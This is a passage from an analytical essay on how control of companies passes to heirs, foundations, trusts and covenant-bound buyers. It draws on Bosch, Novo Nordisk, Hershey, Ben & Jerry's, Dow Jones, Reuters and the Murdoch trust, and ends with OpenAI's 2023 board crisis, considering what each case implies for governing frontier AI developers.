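Profit is a poor guide to how a controller treats people outside the company. The closest evidence on that treatment comes from a 2010 study by Pascual Berrone and his co-authors, which compared the toxic emissions that 194 American companies had to report between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies polluted less than the others, and the difference was greatest near their headquarters. The difference did not depend on whether a family member was chief executive, so this is one of the few findings about a family's control of a company rather than its management. Berrone and his co-authors argue that families value their reputation, including among their neighbours, and will give up some profit to protect it.

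This is the best argument in the literature for letting control pass to an heir. The founder in the earlier examples forgoes money to protect strangers, and here that willingness seems to survive into later generations. But the design is weaker than that of the Danish study, because family companies may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution, such as the age of their factories. The evidence also concerns emissions, which regulators make companies measure and publish every year.

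Family succession looks less favorable when judged by research spending. In Pérez-González's sample, companies about to appoint a relative spent 2.9% of their assets on research and development, compared with 4.6% at those about to appoint an outsider. He warns against blaming the heirs, since the gap existed before they took over. *Revisiting Family Firms* similarly finds that companies run by founders spend more than average on research, while family-run companies spend less, earn higher current profits and pay more of them out. Family companies may therefore have a low *q* partly because they are mature businesses with less growth ahead, which would make the heirs look worse than they are.

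For a frontier developer, lower research spending could mean a slower race or a smaller budget for safety work, and total spending figures don't show which. An heir who preferred steady dividends might unintentionally benefit the public by slowing the race. But an heir to a company that must spend billions of dollars to stay near the frontier would probably have to keep spending or sell, and heirs who would lose their extra votes in a sale have a reason to keep spending.

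The pollution finding applies only partly to AI developers. A family whose factory poisons a river near its headquarters will meet the people who drink from it, and those people will know whose factory it is. But criminals who misuse a model may hurt people on another continent, and investigators may never establish which company's system they used. So an heir's wish to be respected will restrain the company most where outsiders can trace the harm to it.

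## Foundations and trusts that hold control permanently

A founder who has no suitable heir, or who doubts later generations of heirs, can leave the votes to a permanent body, like the invented founder's trust, whose trustees choose their own replacements. Control then passes to new trustees through appointments that few outsiders notice.

In northern Europe this body is usually a foundation, which has a charter and a board but no owners. A business it controls is called a foundation-owned company. *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?* (Thomsen, 2012) lists Robert Bosch, Maersk, Tata and the Guardian as examples. Such companies are most common in Denmark, where foundations control about 1,600 of them, according to *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018).

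The founder gives the shares away irrevocably. As Thomsen explains, descendants can then neither inherit them nor divide them, and the board has a duty to pursue the purpose in the charter. That purpose often combines the company's long-term development with gifts to charity, though some foundations support the founder's descendants.

Foundations and trusts that control companies fill their boards in different ways. The board of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, has nine members. Six join under the foundation's articles, and employees of the Novo companies elect the other three. Milton Hershey, who founded the American chocolate company Hershey, put his controlling shares into a trust for a school for orphans and made the Hershey Trust Company the trustee. In his will he left the trust company's own stock to the same trust, so the trust company's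 directors control the shares that elect them.

When the people who run a foundation or trust appoint one another, no shareholder can remove them, so enforcing the charter falls to public authorities. In Denmark, the Business Authority keeps a register of these foundations. In Pennsylvania, where Hershey is based, the attorney general and a court supervise charitable trusts.

### Bosch: profits in one body, votes in another

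The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of the capital of the German engineering company Robert Bosch. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the charity receives its share of the dividends but has transferred its votes to a partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG. The figures below come from Bosch (2026) and a Robert Bosch Stiftung press release about the family's holding.

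| | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | 94% | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | Almost none | 93% |
| ERBO II, a nonprofit that the family founded | 5% | None |
| Bosch family | 0.001% | 7% |
| The company itself | 1% | None |

If Bosch paid €1 billion in dividends, the charity would receive about €940 million and the family about €10,000. The family used to own more than 7% of the capital and gave nearly all of it to nonprofits, but kept its votes. Now nobody who votes at Bosch has much to gain personally from a higher dividend.

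The Industrietreuhand's partners choose new partners, and they have tended to pick people who once ran Bosch. Franz Fehrenbach, Bosch's chief executive until 2012, later led the partnership and chaired the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, a former finance chief, took over both posts in 2022.

The separation keeps the charity and the company from interfering with each other. Hans Merkle, who ran Bosch for two decades, argued in 1972 that it let the charity work for the common good without calling the company's own practices into question. The charity, which has the public purpose, therefore has no say over what Bosch makes. That control belongs to the partnership, and Bosch describes the partnership's task as safeguarding the company's long-term existence and financial independence. A frontier developer that copied this structure would have to write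 public safety into the duties of the body that holds the votes.

Novo Nordisk's foundation, by contrast, owns more than a quarter of the shares and holds over 70% of the votes, so it depends on the profits of the company it supervises. Among AI developers, OpenAI's nonprofit resembles the Novo foundation in owning shares, while Anthropic's trust, like the Industrietreuhand, has votes but no share of the profits.

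### What the research on foundation-owned companies found

Thomsen and others have tested for thirty years whether foundation-controlled companies do badly, as economic theory predicts, and the prediction has mostly failed. The theory predicts poor performance because the foundation's board members do not get richer when the company prospers, they are hard to remove, and no bidder can take the company over.

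Thomsen and colleagues followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survive beyond forty years, compared with 10% of the rest. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, with equity financing 52% of their assets, compared with 42% for the others. Lower debt makes a company more likely to survive a bad year.

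The survival gap probably exaggerates how much foundations help companies survive. A founder usually gives a foundation a company that has already done well and got through the early years, when most businesses fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of all companies reach their twentieth year and 30% of those reach their fortieth, so 10% of all companies survive for forty years. If foundations took over only twenty-year-old companies and had no effect on them, 30% of theirs would still reach forty, the same gap as in the Danish result.

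The study also found that foundation-owned companies were less likely than others to close or be merged into another company, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them only with family companies. The foundation-owned companies were also much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the researchers ran separate tests on large companies.

Managers stayed longer at foundation-owned companies. After allowing for the number of managers, each of these companies had about 0.07 fewer departures a year than other companies, and 0.03 fewer than family companies. After a year of negative earnings, however, departures rose by 0.09 more at foundation-owned companies than at others, enough to cancel the usual difference. The extra increase was even larger in the comparison with family companies, perhaps because relatives find it hard to dismiss one another. Among large companies,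 the extra increase was not statistically significant.

Two studies found small differences in financial performance between foundation-owned companies and others. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that the foundation-owned companies among Denmark's 300 largest did slightly better than the rest. In Germany, Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies did slightly worse than matched companies.

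The broadest study, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), matched listed foundation-owned companies around the world with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. Its main sample covers 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies earned 12.1% on their assets and had a Tobin's *q* of 1.63, compared with 10% and 1.32 for the others. They also lost less value in the financial crisis and made better acquisitions.

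Founders choose which companies to give away, and hardly anyone gives a foundation a failing one. Schröder and Thomsen answer that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can foresee profits that far ahead. Unusually high profits also tend to fade within about five years, yet these companies' profits showed no sustained decline. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't cover companies that failed or that foundations sold, which a list of surviving foundation-owned companies tends to miss. Foundations so rarely buy or sell control that researchers have few changes to study, so they can't use most of the before-and-after tests that economists have used on heirs. Several foundations also paid for the research, including the Lundbeck Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and the data stop before Novo Nordisk's recent troubles.

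Permanent control by a foundation doesn't seem to cost a company much, and may cost it nothing. The advantage was larger in the life sciences, where customers struggle to judge what they are buying. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that people trust a seller with less reason to cheat them. This may matter for a frontier AI developer, because customers can't easily check its safety claims either. But this trust helps the company's sales, and a company whose customers trust it can still endanger people who never buy from it.

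### Hershey in 2002

In July 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they wanted to sell the company. The trust owned about a third of the equity and had 77% of the votes. More than half its wealth was in Hershey stock, and selling would let it spread the risk. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, according to Fortune (2016).

Education Week (2002) reported that former pupils, townspeople and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale. Fisher asked a court to stop the trustees from committing to a buyer, arguing that a sale would harm the employees and the town. Judge Warren Morgan agreed on September 4. In his opinion, attached to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), he accepted that the deed gave the trustees power over investments but found reason to suspect that they were abusing it.

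The trustees had sworn three years earlier that the school had more money than it would ever need, with about $750 million of income saved up. Pennsylvania law did not require a trust this old to diversify, and the trustees had not explained why they couldn't sell some shares and keep control. Morgan called their argument that they were only exploring options "an affront to the intelligence."

He also noticed that the board had changed. Until the 1980s every member lived in or near the town of Hershey. By 2002 only four of the 17 did, and the others came from as far away as Los Angeles. The deed had not changed, and existing members had presumably thought each new member was a sensible choice.

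An appeal court upheld the order on September 18. One judge, Dante Pellegrini, dissented, arguing that the attorney general may enforce a founder's wishes but has no right to act as a co-trustee while the trustees are still deciding. According to Komoroski, a legal commentator, the trustees settled with Fisher and voted against selling. In October, Morgan ordered them to notify the attorney general promptly in writing if they ever wanted to sell control, as Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reported.

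Whether this was a success depends on what the trust was for. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that Hershey's share price rose by more than 25% relative to the market on news of the planned sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees gave up. They calculate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million of the trust's. On this view, the attorney general, who was running for governor, protected local jobs at the expense of the needy children he was supposed to represent.

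Morgan thought Hershey had cared about the school, the town and the company together, and that the trustees were about to break up his design for money the school did not need. Hershey never ranked the three in the deed, so both Morgan's reading and the trustees' are possible. If a founder wrote only "develop AI safely and for the benefit of all", trustees could likewise argue that selling the company served that purpose.

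### Novo Nordisk in 2025 and 2026

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing momentum in 2025. In May it announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The same day, Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, joined the company's board as an observer, according to the foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. The foundation planned to nominate him as a full member in 2026.

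On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the Novo Nordisk Foundation could not agree on who should be a director. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much bigger change. Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and the other five independent directors decided to leave, and the company cited the foundation's majority of the votes as one reason.

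Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on November 14. Asianet Newsable's *Novo Nordisk brings back former CEO to lead board* called the result unsurprising because the foundation controlled 77% of the votes. The public dispute had lasted less than four weeks. The foundation gave Sørensen two jobs for two to three years: helping the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, restore growth, and finding the next chair (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

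In March 2026 Novo Nordisk's shareholders re-elected Sørensen and added three directors, and the company named another candidate for 2027 (Novo Nordisk, 2026). Its workforce fell from about 78,400 in August 2025 to 68,800 by that meeting, under a restructuring that began before the board changed and had the foundation's support. In November 2026 the company replaced its finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, who had worked there for 27 years. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, counted him as the eighth top executive to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025.

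So a permanent controller can act decisively. The foundation also told the public what it wanted and when its chair would step down. Meta and SpaceX have said less about who will follow their founders. But the foundation stepped in to make the company grow faster, and nobody accused the departing directors of neglecting patients. The case is good evidence that such a body will act when profits disappoint, but it doesn't show that one would act to slow a company down.

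### Objections to bodies that renew themselves

Members who choose their successors can reproduce their own mistakes. A group is still safer than a single heir, provided its members choose well more often than not and their errors are independent. In the earlier example, an heir had an 80% chance of being as willing to make sacrifices as the founder. If the founder's original five trustees were all willing and each replacement has the same 80% chance, then once all five have retired, the chance that at least three of their replacements are willing is about 94%.

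The calculation fails if the same bad judgement shapes every appointment, or if all the candidates come from one small circle. Denmark's circle is small. Jørgensen, the chief executive who left Novo Nordisk in 2025, will chair the drug company Lundbeck (Jæger, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post*, 2026). Knudsen will run the Lundbeck Foundation, a major owner of that company, from January 2027 (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). The new chair of the Novo foundation's investment company sits on the boards of both the foundation and Lundbeck. Letting outsiders fill some seats, as employees do at the Novo foundation, widens the circle a little.

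Trustees who gain nothing from the company's success may also put in little effort, attending a few meetings a year and approving whatever managers propose. The best evidence against this concern is the Danish figures on departures after a loss and the events at Novo Nordisk, which both show foundations reacting to bad results. But companies report their sales every quarter, and nobody sends trustees a similar report on skipped safety tests, so a trustee who waits for bad news could learn of a dangerous release only after the harm. A frontier developer's trustees would need their own technical staff and a right to see internal records.

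Even hard-working trustees can come to think like the managers they supervise, especially if they used to be managers. Defenders reply that former executives know which questions to ask, and Sørensen was hard on his successors. But he chairs both the company and the foundation, so he leads the board that would have to replace him if he did badly at the company. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, the investment company that holds the foundation's shares, but Novo Holdings (2025) announced that its new vice chair would be Britt Meelby Jensen, who joined Novo Nordisk's board the following month.

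The strongest objection is that nobody can complain with much effect. Novo Nordisk's other shareholders own almost three-quarters of the company and could not have kept a single director in office. Investor pressure doesn't seem to be what keeps foundation-owned companies efficient, since Schröder and Thomsen found that those without outside shareholders earned about 3.4 percentage points more on their assets than listed ones. There is less reassurance that foundations will keep to their purpose, because the people a charter is meant to help, such as orphans or the general public, usually can't sue.

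A public official can sue for them, as Fisher did, but may be running for office or care about something the founder did not. The dissent in the Hershey case points to a partial remedy. If the official's job is to enforce the founder's wishes, the charter has to state those wishes precisely enough for a judge to tell when trustees have violated them. "Never sell control" is precise enough, but "act for the benefit of humanity" probably isn't. However, a more specific charter makes it harder for later trustees to adapt when the technology changes.

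## Promises and independent boards without voting control

Hershey's trustees and Novo Nordisk's foundation could act because they had the votes. A founder who sells the whole company gives the votes to the buyer and can then only ask for a promise. A mission covenant is a contractual promise to protect a purpose, held by people without voting control. In one, the buyer might agree to keep a safety team, leave some decisions to an independent committee, or fund a charity every year.

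Like a foundation's charter, the promise must be precise enough for a judge to tell whether the buyer has broken it. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and in a takeover those are the buyer and the company it is buying. Once the sale closes, the buyer owns the company and would have to sue itself. The contract must therefore give an outsider, such as the founder, a committee or a charity, an explicit right to enforce the promise. The outsider also needs money, because suing a large company can cost millions of dollars and committee members with no stake gain nothing personally by winning. A careful seller makes the buyer pay the outsider's legal fees.

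A court that finds a breach normally orders the company to compensate whoever sued for its losses. Suppose the buyer of the invented company promises not to release a model without the committee's approval, releases one anyway and makes $1 billion. The committee may collect nothing, because it has no losses. To prevent the release, it needs to get an injunction beforehand, which is a court order that forbids or requires a particular act. To get an injunction that early, a claimant generally has to show that it is likely to win and that money could not repair the harm. The contract can instead fix a payment for each breach, though courts reject sums that look more like a punishment than an estimate of the loss.

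### Ben & Jerry's

In April 2000, the consumer-goods group Unilever agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its left-wing campaigns and gifts to charity, for $43.60 a share, or $326 million (Unilever, 2000). Page and Katz (2012) argue in *Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* that the law did not force the company's directors to accept the highest offer, though many people believe it did, and that the directors overestimated their risk of losing a lawsuit if they had tried to stay independent. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, got a covenant instead of independence.

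The merger agreement, which Cohen later submitted to a court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), set up a board of eleven. Seven independent directors would choose their own successors, a company called Meadowbrook Lane would pick two directors, Unilever would pick one, and the chief executive would have the last seat. Unilever owned every share through a subsidiary, but it had to elect the candidates each group put forward. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

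Ben & Jerry's independent board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block new products, marketing or licensing that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, had the last word on the annual business plan, and chose the chief executive after consulting the board. It also promised at least $1.1 million a year for charity, rising with inflation and sales, much of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. But after ten years, Unilever could stop if the Foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to it.

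The same agreement required Ben & Jerry's to pay Unilever a fixed $11.9 million if it committed certain breaches before the sale closed, because the loss would be hard to calculate. The social mission clauses set no such sum, although the loss from breaching them would be even harder to calculate.

It was also unclear who could sue. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. But the agreement has a section headed "No Third-Party Beneficiaries," and the independent directors were not parties to it.

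For two decades this hardly mattered. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing that gives one side's account, credits the board with saving a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients. Unilever paid the Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years, according to the filing. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee.

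The board sued in July 2022 to stop that sale. A judge refused to block it in August because the company had not proved that the sale would harm its social mission or confuse customers, according to Corporate Board Member's *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Fiasco*. The two sides settled in December. The sale stood, but Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority and agreed to pay $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million over ten years to a group that buys from Palestinian farmers.

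In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later alleged that it had also blocked a post criticizing President Trump on his inauguration day. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. In December 2025 it spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within ten days Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and bylaws that limited directors to nine years, including years already served. Mittal lost her seat immediately. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had ties to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

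Magnum argues that it did not remove anyone, because the directors had become ineligible. The merger agreement bars "Ineligible Directors" and requires directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct. The directors reply that the agreement contains no term limit, and that most of those who lost their seats had served less than nine years.

The court took 21 months to decide who could make these arguments. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel ruled that, under the plain meaning of the agreement, neither the independent directors nor the Foundation could sue on the company's behalf. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over $4.5 million in missed payments. Their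 lawyers had warned that if only Unilever or the chief executive it appoints can sue for Ben & Jerry's, Unilever will police itself.

Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors five days after the ruling and signalled that it would replace the Foundation. Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, but the company says it followed the merger agreement. The Foundation has lost its funding and its office. It said in Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026) that it would stop work on December 31 unless a court ruled in its favour. The lawsuit was continuing as of December 1. Magnum disputes the Foundation's account, according to Brady (2026) in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while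 its cofounder campaigns against the owner*.

The covenant delayed Unilever for about two decades and made it pay, but it has not stopped Magnum. Unilever's chief counsel once said that the board's permanence meant Unilever could not "run out the clock." But the sole shareholder could rewrite the bylaws and choose the chief executive, and the directors could not make the company sue. Customers have not enforced the promise either. Cohen has called for a boycott, but Magnum reports that the brand's sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter.

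Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accuses Mittal, the chair, of abusive and discriminatory behaviour. She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Whoever is right, the agreement offered no good way to settle such a charge. Only her fellow independent directors could ask for her removal, and she had worked with them for years. An owner who wanted her out, for good reasons or bad, had to persuade them or find a way around them. An arbitrator whom both sides had accepted in advance could have heard the complaint.

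### Dow Jones and the Bancroft family

The Bancroft family had controlled Dow Jones, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, for generations. In 2007 it held about a quarter of the company's shares and 64% of the votes. That May, Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share, about 65% above the market price, which valued the company at roughly $5 billion. The family at first rejected the offer, and several members feared for the paper's independence.

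To win over the family, News Corporation signed an editorial agreement that created a special committee of five outsiders, paid by the company. News Corporation could not appoint or dismiss the *Journal*'s managing editor or the head of its opinion pages without the committee's approval. Enough of the family accepted, and the sale closed in December 2007.

Four months later the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned with a severance package, saying that new owners should choose their own editor. The committee could veto dismissals, but Brauchli had resigned, and the committee complained publicly that it had heard too late to do its job. It then approved his replacement, Robert Thomson, whom Murdoch had already brought in as the paper's publisher.

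The safeguard did not stop Murdoch from choosing his own editor. Its trigger was clear, but the company could avoid it by reaching terms with the editor. The family members who had wanted the protection no longer owned any of the company, and a committee that goes to court to keep an editor who has agreed to leave will probably lose. Murdoch still paid the $60 a share he had first offered. The committee's main effect was probably to make it easier for reluctant Bancrofts to sell. They could have known the safeguard was weak, because Murdoch had given similar undertakings when he bought *The Times* of London in 1981, and its editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure a year later.

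A newspaper can remain independent after a change of editor, though. In 2015 the *Journal* exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, in which Murdoch had invested about $125 million. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had asked him to stop the story, but he refused to intervene. The agreement may have influenced him. He may also have thought that killing the story would ruin the newspaper he had bought.

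### The Reuters Founders Share

British newspaper owners adopted principles for the news agency Reuters in 1941, the first of which was that Reuters must never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave one special share, the Founders Share, to a company run by trustees. That share normally has no influence, but if someone tries to take control without the trustees' consent, it carries enough votes to defeat them.

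This goes further than an ordinary mission covenant because the right is part of the company's constitution, and the trustees can exercise it by voting, without having to persuade a judge. The trustees also aren't the only people involved in choosing new members, since the committee that proposes them has included judges from the European Court of Human Rights.

In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to merge with Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, which the first of the Reuters Trust Principles forbade. The trustees could have stopped the merger, but they consented. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive.

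In return, the family agreed to support the principles and to vote as the trustees directed on matters the trustees believed threatened those principles. The exemption lasts only while the family controls Woodbridge, and the Founders Share still applies to anyone else who seeks control. The merger went through in April 2008.

The share did not stop or delay the successor, and its effect on the price, if any, is unclear. It let the trustees set terms for a buyer they accepted, and those terms also bind later generations of the family. The trustees may have been right about the finances. But guardians who can waive a principle to rescue a company must judge how badly it needs rescuing, and their information will usually come from managers who want the deal. At a frontier developer, a board short of money for computing could cite the same need to justify a sale to almost anyone.

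### The Murdoch family trust

Murdoch's own succession tested a different promise. Page and Katz distinguish the threat of a takeover from the danger that a founder's commitment will fade, and ask how founders can protect an enterprise from their own changing preferences. Murdoch did something similar in 1999, when he and his second wife, Anna, were divorcing, by setting up a trust that came to hold about 40% of the votes in both Fox and News Corp, the two companies that now make up his business. He had four of the trust's eight votes, and his four eldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, had one each. After his death, his votes would disappear and the four would have equal power.

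By 2023 Rupert Murdoch wanted his son Lachlan, who ran both Fox and News Corp, to have sole control. The family trust was irrevocable, but it allowed changes made in good faith for the sole benefit of the heirs. Murdoch argued that all the heirs would be better off if nobody could alter the conservative direction of Fox News. The other three heirs objected because they would lose their votes, which together could have outvoted Lachlan's.

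Edmund Gorman, a probate commissioner in Nevada, heard the case in private. In December 2024 he found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in bad faith, and ruled against the change. Another judge had to confirm his decision, and Murdoch's side planned to contest it. The family settled in September 2025. Prudence, Elisabeth and James received about $1.1 billion each and gave up their places in the trust, and a new trust gave Lachlan control of the votes until 2050.

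The safeguard delayed the founder's chosen successor for less than two years and raised the price of control to about $3.3 billion. The objectors could hold out that long because they had lawyers, fortunes of their own, and a rule that Murdoch could not change alone. But the right belonged to them, so they could give it up for money. The trust also protected equality among the children rather than any purpose of the companies, so the ruling is of little help in predicting how a court would treat heirs who had abandoned a mission.

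### What made the difference

| | Who held the right | Source of money | Clarity of the trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors, who could not sue for the company | Unilever for two directors, by one report; unsettled for the rest | Vague on the mission, clearer on removing directors | Long delay, some payments, then the owner replaced the board |
| Dow Jones | Committee of five | News Corporation | Clear, but a resignation avoided it | Almost none |
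| Reuters | Trustees with a special share | The company | Clear | Trustees consented, on conditions |
| Murdoch trust | Three heirs | Their own fortunes | Clear event, but a disputed test of good faith | Short delay, about $3.3 billion |

The people who fought hardest had the most to gain personally, which is also why they settled. Suppose three heirs would need at least $2 billion to give up a veto, and the successor would pay up to $4 billion for control. They will agree on a price in between, and both sides will be better off. If the veto also protected strangers from a dangerous product, nobody in the negotiation would have a reason to consider that. Guardians who can't profit from a settlement avoid this problem, but the company they are supposed to restrain often pays their lawyers.

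The document that grants a right also matters. Ben & Jerry's directors had a contract and needed a court to enforce it, while the Reuters trustees had votes that counted at a shareholders' meeting. A buyer of a frontier developer could break a contract in an afternoon by releasing a model, and a ruling nearly two years later would not recall the copies. A safeguard that works only through lawsuits is therefore poorly suited to preventing irreversible harm, unless the claimant can get an injunction within days.

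A seller could improve on these covenants without keeping control. The covenant could specify an event that outsiders can check, such as a release without a completed safety test. It could require the buyer to put money for legal costs into a separate account at the time of the sale, so that the buyer couldn't cut off the funding during a dispute. It could also set the guardians' terms of office, so that a change to the bylaws couldn't alter them. Or the seller could give the right to enforce the covenant to a public official who has a budget and no stake to sell, as OpenAI did in its undertakings to two state attorneys general.

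### Promises that leave no lawsuit

These four cases are famous because somebody objected or because the company was well known. Suppose buyers make 100 such promises and break 20, and the people those promises protected sue in 10 of the 20 cases. Someone who studied only the court files would find 10 disputed promises and might decide that covenants never work, although buyers kept 80 of the 100.

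The error can also run the other way, because the absence of a dispute is weak evidence that a buyer kept its promises. The ten broken promises that nobody sued over would look just like the 80 that the buyers kept. A committee may not learn of a breach or may lack the money to contest it, and a company can pay an objector to leave, as the Brauchli episode shows.

Buyers who sign covenants are not typical either. A buyer who intends to ignore a company's purpose may refuse to sign one, or may offer more money to a seller who doesn't ask for one. If only sympathetic buyers sign, a good record of compliance would partly reflect their sympathy.

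The date of the study matters too, because Unilever's promise would have counted as a success before 2021. Page and Katz, writing a decade after the sale, found that some of Ben & Jerry's social practices had lasted, and thought that joining Unilever might have advanced its mission more than independence would have. A fairer test would start with a list of sales instead of a list of disputes. Page and Katz name several other social-purpose companies bought by multinationals, including The Body Shop, Stonyfield Farm and Tom's of Maine. Researchers could record what each buyer promised and check what it had done ten and twenty years later.

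## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the board

Unlike Ben & Jerry's independent directors, who had a promise but no votes, OpenAI's directors had full legal control in November 2023. No shareholder could outvote them, yet they could not stop Sam Altman from returning as chief executive within a week of his firing.

### Who could remove whom in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator describes it as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders to elect directors. The sitting directors filled vacancies and could vote one another off the board. When OpenAI added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for computing, the nonprofit's board controlled that too. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board and no vote.

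Six people sat on the board that November. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive, and neither the staff nor the investors could dismiss a member. An attorney general could have asked a court to step in over a breach of duty, but probably not within a weekend.

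### Five days in November

中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, reports that Sutskever told Altman on a video call on Friday, November 17, that the board had fired him. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman and had also removed Brockman from the board. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

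Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back.

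The staff's threat to leave worked because most of what the nonprofit controlled depended on them. If 700 people had left, the directors would have kept some models and contracts but had almost nobody to work on them. OpenAI had not yet reached the point that Sutskever and Brockman foresaw in 2017, when the company would matter far more than the people who left it.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a salary and a team for an uncertain job search. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, so the signatories could expect to move together and keep the same leaders. They could also have resumed much of their work there, because Microsoft held a licence to most of OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres that OpenAI used.

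The staff had a financial reason to use that option, because investors were already preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that would nearly triple OpenAI's valuation. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the old price could expect nearly $3 million, but probably not if the company fell apart first. Reuters reported that some investors were also considering suing the directors. The investors would have had a weak case, because OpenAI had warned them in writing to treat their investment "in the spirit of a donation." But Microsoft reportedly had yet to deliver much of the computing power it had promised, and the directors could not train models without it.

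It is hard to say which of the three mattered most, since each strengthened the others. The letter is also weak evidence of what the staff thought of Altman. 中国企业家杂志 points out that Murati, who had reported problems with his management to the board, was the first to sign, and that Sutskever signed too. Both may have feared the company's collapse more than they wanted Altman back. The directors weakened their position by giving the staff no example of the conduct they objected to, so anyone inclined to support them had little evidence to cite.

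The directors got some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, and a law firm reviewed the dismissal. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the law firm had concluded that the directors acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. The directors' attempt to replace the chief executive ended up changing the board that appoints him, although nobody had the legal power to force them out.

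### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation that controlled its own operations, and the nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and make grants in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating.

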